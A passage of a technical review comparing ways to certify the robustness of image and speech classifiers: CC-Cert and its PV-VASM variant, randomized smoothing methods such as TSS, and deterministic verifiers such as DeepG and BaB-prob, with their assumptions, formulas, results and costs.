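In March 2026, Kushnir and colleagues, including CC-Cert's first author, Pautov, revised the method into PV-VASM, a version for classifiers that distinguish genuine speech from computer-generated speech. They object that CC-Cert's theory requires the exact value of $C$, and that assuming the same value for every transformation is generally wrong. They expect this assumption to make results too cautious, although in the rare-failure example it makes them not cautious enough.

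PV-VASM uses the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. With only two classes, the classifier is wrong exactly when this probability falls below 1/2, so Lemma 1 adds no looseness. The program finds one temperature, of magnitude at most 50, for all repetitions. It then estimates an upper limit for $C$ from the same samples and uses that limit in Theorem 1. It splits the permitted error probability $\alpha$, usually one in a million, equally between the estimate of $C$ and the theorem. A recording passes only if its bound is below $\varepsilon$ and the theorem's share of the error is below $\alpha/2$.

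The main test used 300 recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly, half of them genuine and half synthetic.

| Change to the recording | Copies | PCA at $\varepsilon$ = 0.00001 | PCA at 0.001 | PCA at 0.05 | Average bound | Average error probability from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5–3 kHz | 40 × 500 | 97.67% | 98.33% | 99.00% | 0.0049 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
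| Pitch shift, up to 6 semitones either way | 40 × 500 | 58.67% | 61.33% | 62.33% | 0.3506 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Background noise, 15–30 decibels below the speech | 12 × 500 | 34.00% | 34.67% | 43.00% | 0.1038 | 0.1687 |

PCA is low for both pitch shifts and background noise. For pitch shifts, the error probabilities are tiny but the bounds are high. For noise, the average bound is lower, but the samples vary so much that many recordings fail the requirement on the error probability. With 12 repetitions of 500 samples, a recording meets that requirement only if the upper limit for $C$ is below about 1.5. With 40 repetitions, the limit could be as high as 3.4, so some recordings might pass after more sampling.

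In the low-pass results, dividing 20,000 copies into 40 repetitions gives an average error probability of 8.3 × 10⁻¹³. Using all the copies in a single repetition raises it to 0.00052, while the average bound barely changes, from 0.0049 to 0.0047.

For synthetic speech, the bound covers a whole generator and limits the probability that the classifier mistakes a randomly generated recording for a genuine one. The bound for Vosk, an open-source speech generator, was 0.135, calculated from 130,000 recordings. It fell to 0.069 after further training on Vosk's output. For a commercial generator from ElevenLabs, it fell from 0.331 to 0.200. But before the extra training, only the result for ElevenLabs missed the requirement on the error probability, and afterwards the results for five of the six generators did. Their error probabilities ranged from 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Vosk (a narrow miss) to 0.0039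 for ElevenLabs.

Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an over-cautious bound from a fragile classifier. The number of wrong answers would largely distinguish the two, but their tables omit it. At a true error rate of 5%, an estimate from 130,000 recordings would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

### Does the estimate repair the method?

PV-VASM is also unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 1, except on one copy in 10,000, where it gives 0. A sample of 20,000 copies misses every failure 13.5% of the time. All sampled values are then equal, so the estimate of $C$ and its upper limit are both 0. The program returns a bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and an error probability of less than one in a million. If the sample contains a failure, the bound rises above 0.002, which is enough to block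 a certificate at 0.001 without the estimate. The estimate is useful when a sample contains no failure but its values vary widely.

Limiting the temperature helps in a similar way. At $|t| = 50$, a single copy with a probability of 0.6 for the right class, in a repetition of 500, is enough to keep the bound above 0.00001. Near misses therefore raise the bound, but a sudden jump affects it only if the sample contains that jump. Kushnir and colleagues expect better results from a wider range of temperatures. More recordings would pass, but a clean sample could also more easily produce a bound far lower than the number of draws supports.

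The interval for $C$ uses McKay's approximation, which was derived for normally distributed data with a small coefficient of variation. But the exponential values in this method are usually skewed, and Theorem 1 assumes that they are. The paper recommends a replacement such as the bootstrap when $C$ is large, but gives no cut-off. The bootstrap resamples the existing sample, so it cannot account for failures that the sample doesn't contain.

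The printed formula also appears to contain a mistake. For $m$ copies and an estimate $\hat c$, it gives the upper limit as

$$\tilde c = \left(\frac{\chi^2\,(1+\hat c^2)}{m\,\hat c^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is a low percentile of the chi-square distribution. McKay's formula subtracts 1 from the fraction before taking the power. With 20,000 copies, $\alpha$ at one in a million and an estimate of 1, the printed version gives an "upper" limit of 0.73, below the estimate itself. With the subtraction it is 1.05. The printed version could not have produced the average error probability of 0.17 for background noise, so the experiments presumably used a different formula. Anyone coding the method from the paper should restore the missing term and refuse a certificate when the estimate is above about 4.4, where the corrected formula no longer gives a finite limit for 20,000 copies.

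Counting wrong answers is enough to support part of the low-pass result. At these settings, a recording that passes at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 must have had no wrong answers in 20,000 copies. Clopper–Pearson then limits the failure probability to 0.00015 with 95% confidence, or to 0.0007 with the one-in-a-million error probability that PV-VASM aims for. The 98.33% at 0.001 therefore holds without any assumption about $C$. The 97.67% at 0.00001 still depends on one, because counting would require about 300,000 copies per recording with no wrong answers at 95% confidence, or 1.4 million at an error probability of one in a million. Reporting only the weaker threshold would change the result little, since 295 recordings pass at that threshold and 293 at the stricter one.

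*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (November 2026) deals with unseen failures in a different problem, certifying that programs written by a language model improve on an existing program, including on their worst cases. Because the sample may lack the rarest bad outcomes, the method replaces the top share of the distribution with the worst possible value. CC-Cert could take the same precaution by setting $Z$ to 1 for the share of transformations the sample could have missed. For 6,000 clean draws, Clopper–Pearson puts that share at up to 0.0005. The Chernoff–Cramér bound could then never fall below 0.0005, because each transformation with $Z$ = 1 adds at least its own probability to the bound.

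## Choosing between CC-Cert, randomized smoothing and deterministic verifiers

CC-Cert cannot rule out a failure between its sampled parameter values. Randomized smoothing and deterministic verifiers can, so they give worst-case guarantees. Randomized smoothing relies on a vote that can only change slowly as the parameters change, while a deterministic verifier bounds the network's outputs over the whole parameter range at once.

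| | CC-Cert | Randomized smoothing | Deterministic verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model gets the certificate? | The network as it is | A vote built around the network | The network as it is |
| Which parameters does it cover? | Random draws from one distribution | Every value in a range | Every value in a range |
| What does it assume? | A coefficient of variation near 1 | Independent draws, and transformations that combine in a known way | Access to the weights, and layers the verifier can handle |
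| What does it cost? | 6,000 passes per tested image, then one per prediction | Often 1,000 to 100,000 passes per tested image, and many per prediction | Seconds to minutes per image, then one pass per prediction |
| How large can the network be? | Any size that can run thousands of times | At least a ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Usually much smaller |

### A vote over brightness shifts

Randomized smoothing usually adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. Its guarantee covers changes up to a certain Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. This helps little against brightness changes. Adding 0.4 to all 3,072 values of a small colour image (on a scale from 0 to 1) moves it a distance of about 22. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the guarantee reaches only 1.16, even if the network gives the same answer for 99% of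 the noisy copies.

In 2020, Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, randomized the parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed model adds a random shift to the whole image, asks the network for a class, repeats this many times and returns the winner. The method relies on shifts adding up, so that a shift of 0.4 followed by one of 0.1 equals a single shift of 0.5. (This fails if the program clips pixel values at 0 and 1.)

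Suppose the random shifts have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2 and the winning class gets at least a share $q$ of the votes. The winner then stays the same for every brightness shift smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $q$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.2 × 2.326 = 0.465, which includes ±40%. With $q$ = 0.97 it is only 0.376, which does not.

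The formula assumes that the network's failures fall where they most help an attacker. For an attacker who brightens the image, the worst case is that the network fails on the largest random shifts. If it fails on 1% of the shifts, these are the ones above 0.465. Brightening by 0.4 moves the centre of the random shifts from 0 to 0.4, which puts 37% of them above 0.465, so the right class still wins with at least 63% of the votes. If the network fails on 3% of the shifts, the worst-case failures are those above 0.376. After the same brightening, as many as 55% of the shifts can be failures, so the vote can change.

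To cover ±40%, the winning class needs only 97.7% of the vote. About 300 unanimous votes establish this with an error probability of 0.001, compared with the 6,000 copies CC-Cert uses. But randomized smoothing certifies the vote, while CC-Cert certifies the network itself. Suppose a network fails only on brightness shifts between 0.30 and 0.31. These make up 0.6% of the random shifts used in the vote, so the vote has a radius of about 0.50, which covers ±40%. The network on its own still fails every time someone brightens the image by 0.305. Its failure probability under uniform shifts of up to 40% either way is 1.25%, so CC-Cert would almost certainly not certify it at a threshold of 0.0001.

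### Why rotation is harder

Rotating a digital image by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. The vote on a rotated image is therefore not quite a vote over rotations of the original, so the argument for brightness changes no longer holds.

Fischer and colleagues bound the size of this interpolation error and add a second layer of smoothing, with pixel noise, to make the network tolerate it. One version of their method estimates the error from training images and checks that the bound holds for at least 99% of images, so the guarantee applies to a random image, not to every image. On CIFAR-10, it reached a certified accuracy of 56%, with a median certified angle of 25°, and took 96 seconds per image. On the full ImageNet, certified accuracy was 23%, but they computed the error bound from ten random rotations instead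 of all rotations, so the guarantee formally covers only random rotations.

Another version bounds the error for each image the system receives. Because the system never sees the original, this version first works out every original that could have produced the received image. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 10°, the smoothed model correctly classified 98% of attacked images, and the method could certify 76% of those. Each image took about 46 seconds.

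*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) instead smooths the classifier with pixel noise only and tests it at a grid of angles. For each grid angle, the vote gives a distance from the rotated image within which the answer cannot change. The whole range is safe if every rotation in it produces an image within the distance found for at least one grid image.

The method must still bound the distance between the grid images and all the rotations between them. It measures this distance at many points on a second, finer grid, then uses a limit on how fast pixels can change per degree to bound the distance between those points. This limit depends on the image's contrast and each pixel's distance from the centre, not on the network. With 556 angles and 200 finer steps between neighbours, the calculation takes under 2 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Voting takes most of the computation. At up to 10,000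 votes per angle, it could require 5.6 million passes through the network, although the program moves on as soon as an angle is clearly safe and stops at the first one it cannot certify.

### What smoothed models achieve

Li and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of 500 test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the entire range.

| Transformation | Range | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
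|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | not given |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |

*General Lipschitz*, by Korzh and colleagues, improves on some of these results. It bounds how fast the vote share can change as the parameters move away from zero. A numerical procedure estimates this bound once for each network and transformation, and certifying an image then requires only the votes. Korzh and colleagues compare their method with their own run of TSS on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50.

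| Transformation | Range | *General Lipschitz* | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Contrast and brightness | contrast × 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Translation | ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast and translation | × 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 9% | not given |

The gain is large for translation and small for brightness. The last row reaches only 9% because the random changes spread the vote so widely that the right class often gets less than half of it. The method also works only for transformations where two applications in a row equal one application with different parameters, which excludes rotation and scaling. The bound is a numerical estimate, so it adds an error that the vote's confidence level does not include.

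### The price of the vote

A smoothed model needs many forward passes for each prediction, both during certification and after deployment. At 1,000 passes per prediction, a million predictions take a billion passes. An ordinary network takes a million passes for the same predictions, plus about 3 million for a one-off CC-Cert test on 500 images.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives 100,000 passes and an error probability of 0.001 as standard practice for certification. Many of those passes are unnecessary, since ten may be enough to see that an image will fail certification. Voráček's procedure updates the confidence interval as the votes come in and stops once the answer is clear, without weakening the guarantee. The 0.001 error probability is much larger than the one claimed for CC-Cert, and across 500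 images the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 39%. But unlike CC-Cert's figure, the 0.001 does not depend on the coefficient of variation.

Accepting a weaker guarantee takes less computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the votes with a quick test that they calibrate on sample images. For small pixel changes on ImageNet, this reduces the passes per image from 2,000 to 51, while the share of images that get a certificate falls from 70% to 56%. The method guarantees only that, on average over many future inputs, the test approves at most 5% whose answer an attacker has changed. It gives no such limit for any particular image.

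Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with random scaling of up to 30%, an ordinary network was 50.0% accurate and the smoothed one 37.4%. Stronger attacks barely changed either figure. Choosing the smoothed model here means losing about 13 points of measured accuracy in exchange for a guarantee that covers 26.4% of images.

### Enclosing every transformed image

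A deterministic verifier leaves the network unchanged. For rotations, the starting point is DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, a 2020 paper that uses DeepG, explains that the method encloses all the transformed images in a larger set and passes that set to a second program, DeepPoly, which checks the network on the whole set.

To build the enclosure, DeepG treats each pixel's brightness as a function of the rotation angle and bounds it with two straight lines, one below and one above. It first fits the lines to sampled angles, then uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change to move them far enough apart that they also hold between the samples. The enclosure contains every rotated image, along with many images that no rotation could produce.

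DeepPoly then carries the lines through the network layer by layer. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, but most networks also use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If a unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output is never above the line $0.75z + 0.75$, so the verifier uses that line as an upper bound on the output. At $z = 0$ the line gives 0.75 although the true output is 0, and such errors build up over the layers. If the right class still has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, the proof is complete. Otherwise the network may fail for some angle, or the lines may be too loose, and the assessor can try again with narrower ranges of angles.

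Fischer and colleagues report that DeepG certified 87% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30°, at 35 seconds per image, and 97% with finer splitting. On CIFAR-10, it certified 62.5% for rotations of up to 10°. Li and colleagues, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, list only 10.6% for DeepG at ±30° and nothing for scaling of ±30%.

Later verifiers tighten the enclosure. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the straight lines with piecewise linear ones that follow each pixel's curve more closely, and reports considerable gains on benchmark networks. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improves both the lines and the step that covers the gaps between samples. Its open-source tool, Super-DeepG, runs on GPUs and is faster and more precise than earlier verifiers for rotation, scaling,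 shearing and translation. An assessor with a small network and access to its weights should probably try Super-DeepG first.

Another approach, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network so that the angle or colour shift becomes an input. Verifiers written for pixel noise can then be used directly, as *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes. That paper deals with networks that steer a system from camera images in which several objects may move in different ways at once.

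Network size remains the main obstacle for verifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that deciding every case exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so most verifiers leave some cases undecided in order to run faster. Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe verification as typically limited to smaller models with known architectures.

Some transformations need no verifier. For example, shifting an image by whole pixels, up to 6 in each direction, produces only 13 × 13 = 169 images, and running the network on all of them gives the exact worst case.

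### Failure probabilities from the weights

Verifiers can also be used to bound the probability that a random input perturbation changes the network's decision, as CC-Cert does. PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019 with CC-Cert's co-author Ivan Oseledets, computes linear bounds on the network's output and then the probability that the lower bound stays on the correct side of the decision threshold. This probability is easy to compute for Gaussian input noise, because the linear bound is then Gaussian too. The result is valid but may be too loose to show whether the network is robust.

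*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases. It picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so it no longer adds approximation error. The method adds up the probabilities over all cases and keeps splitting until the total is precise enough to give an answer. Given enough time, this always happens for a ReLU network.

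The table gives the share of test problems that each method decided within 120 seconds. Deciding a problem can mean showing either that the network is robust or that it is not, so these figures do not measure how robust the networks are. The BaB-prob figures come from the better of its two versions.

| Network | PROVEN | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 70% | 100% |
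| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 33% |

These networks are far smaller than a ResNet-50, and the problems allow a failure probability of 5%, which is 500 times the usual CC-Cert threshold of 0.0001. The problems add Gaussian noise to the inputs rather than rotating them or changing their brightness. The program also estimates its probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, so the published results are not purely deterministic either.

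When a transformation has a single parameter, an assessor can use an ordinary verifier to bound the failure probability. For an angle between −10° and 10°, the assessor divides the range into 20,000 pieces of 0.001° and verifies each one. If at most two pieces remain unproved and the angle is uniformly distributed, the failure probability is at most 0.0001. This method needs no assumption about the coefficient of variation, but it takes 20,000 verifier runs, and the number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter.

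### The "smoothing" rows in CC-Cert's results

In the results table of *CC-Cert*, "smoothing" models are networks trained on randomly transformed images, as the base network of a smoothed model would be. They made each prediction in a single pass without a vote, so the table's "plain" and "smoothing" rows are not a comparison with randomized smoothing.

This training raises PCA in some cases and lowers it in others. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, it raises PCA from 16.4% to 97.6% for MNIST rotations and from 11.0% to 57.8% for blurred CIFAR-10 images. It lowers PCA from 71.0% to 67.4% for CIFAR-10 rotations and from 35.2% to 25.6% for CIFAR-10 translations.

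*CC-Cert* contains no direct comparison with a smoothed model or a deterministic verifier, and neither do the later papers. Korzh and colleagues cite the method but compare their results only with other smoothing methods. Wang and Tsiotras classify it as sampling-based and test their own method only against methods that use the network's weights.

Comparing scores from separate papers can mislead. For brightness changes of ±40% on CIFAR-10, CC-Cert's augmented network has a PCA of 61.8%, while TSS certifies 87.0% against every shift in the range. TSS scores higher despite giving the stronger guarantee, even though CC-Cert uses architectures and training procedures from TSS. A smoothed network's vote can stay correct at brightness levels where the network alone fails, and the two programs may also apply the change differently. For rotations of ±10°, the scores are nearly equal but measure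 different guarantees. CC-Cert's plain, unsmoothed network scores 71.0% for random angles, while TSS's smoothed network scores 70.6% for all angles in the range.

### Which method suits which need

| Need | Method |
|---|---|
| An existing network, with natural changes whose distribution is known | CC-Cert, with a count of wrong answers as a check |
| The same, but the system returns only labels | A count of wrong answers with a Clopper–Pearson interval |
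| Someone may choose the brightness or contrast, and many passes per prediction are affordable | Smoothing over that parameter |
| Someone may choose the rotation or scale, and the network is large | Smoothing with a bound on the interpolation error, as in TSS |
| A worst-case guarantee for a small network that must stay as it is | A deterministic verifier such as Super-DeepG |
| A failure probability for a small ReLU network under Gaussian input noise | BaB-prob |

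Even a worst-case certificate may do little for security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, which is useful only if the original classification is correct. They imagine a useless classifier that gives every image the same class with a probability of 0.75 and could still be certified on every input.

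Certified accuracy and PCA guard against this during testing. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, the constant classifier would score only 10% on either. After deployment, there are no labels to check predictions against. If a user uploads a picture already rotated by 40° and the classifier gets it wrong, a certificate for a further 10° either way may only confirm that the wrong answer is stable. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to decide where to search for failures, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.
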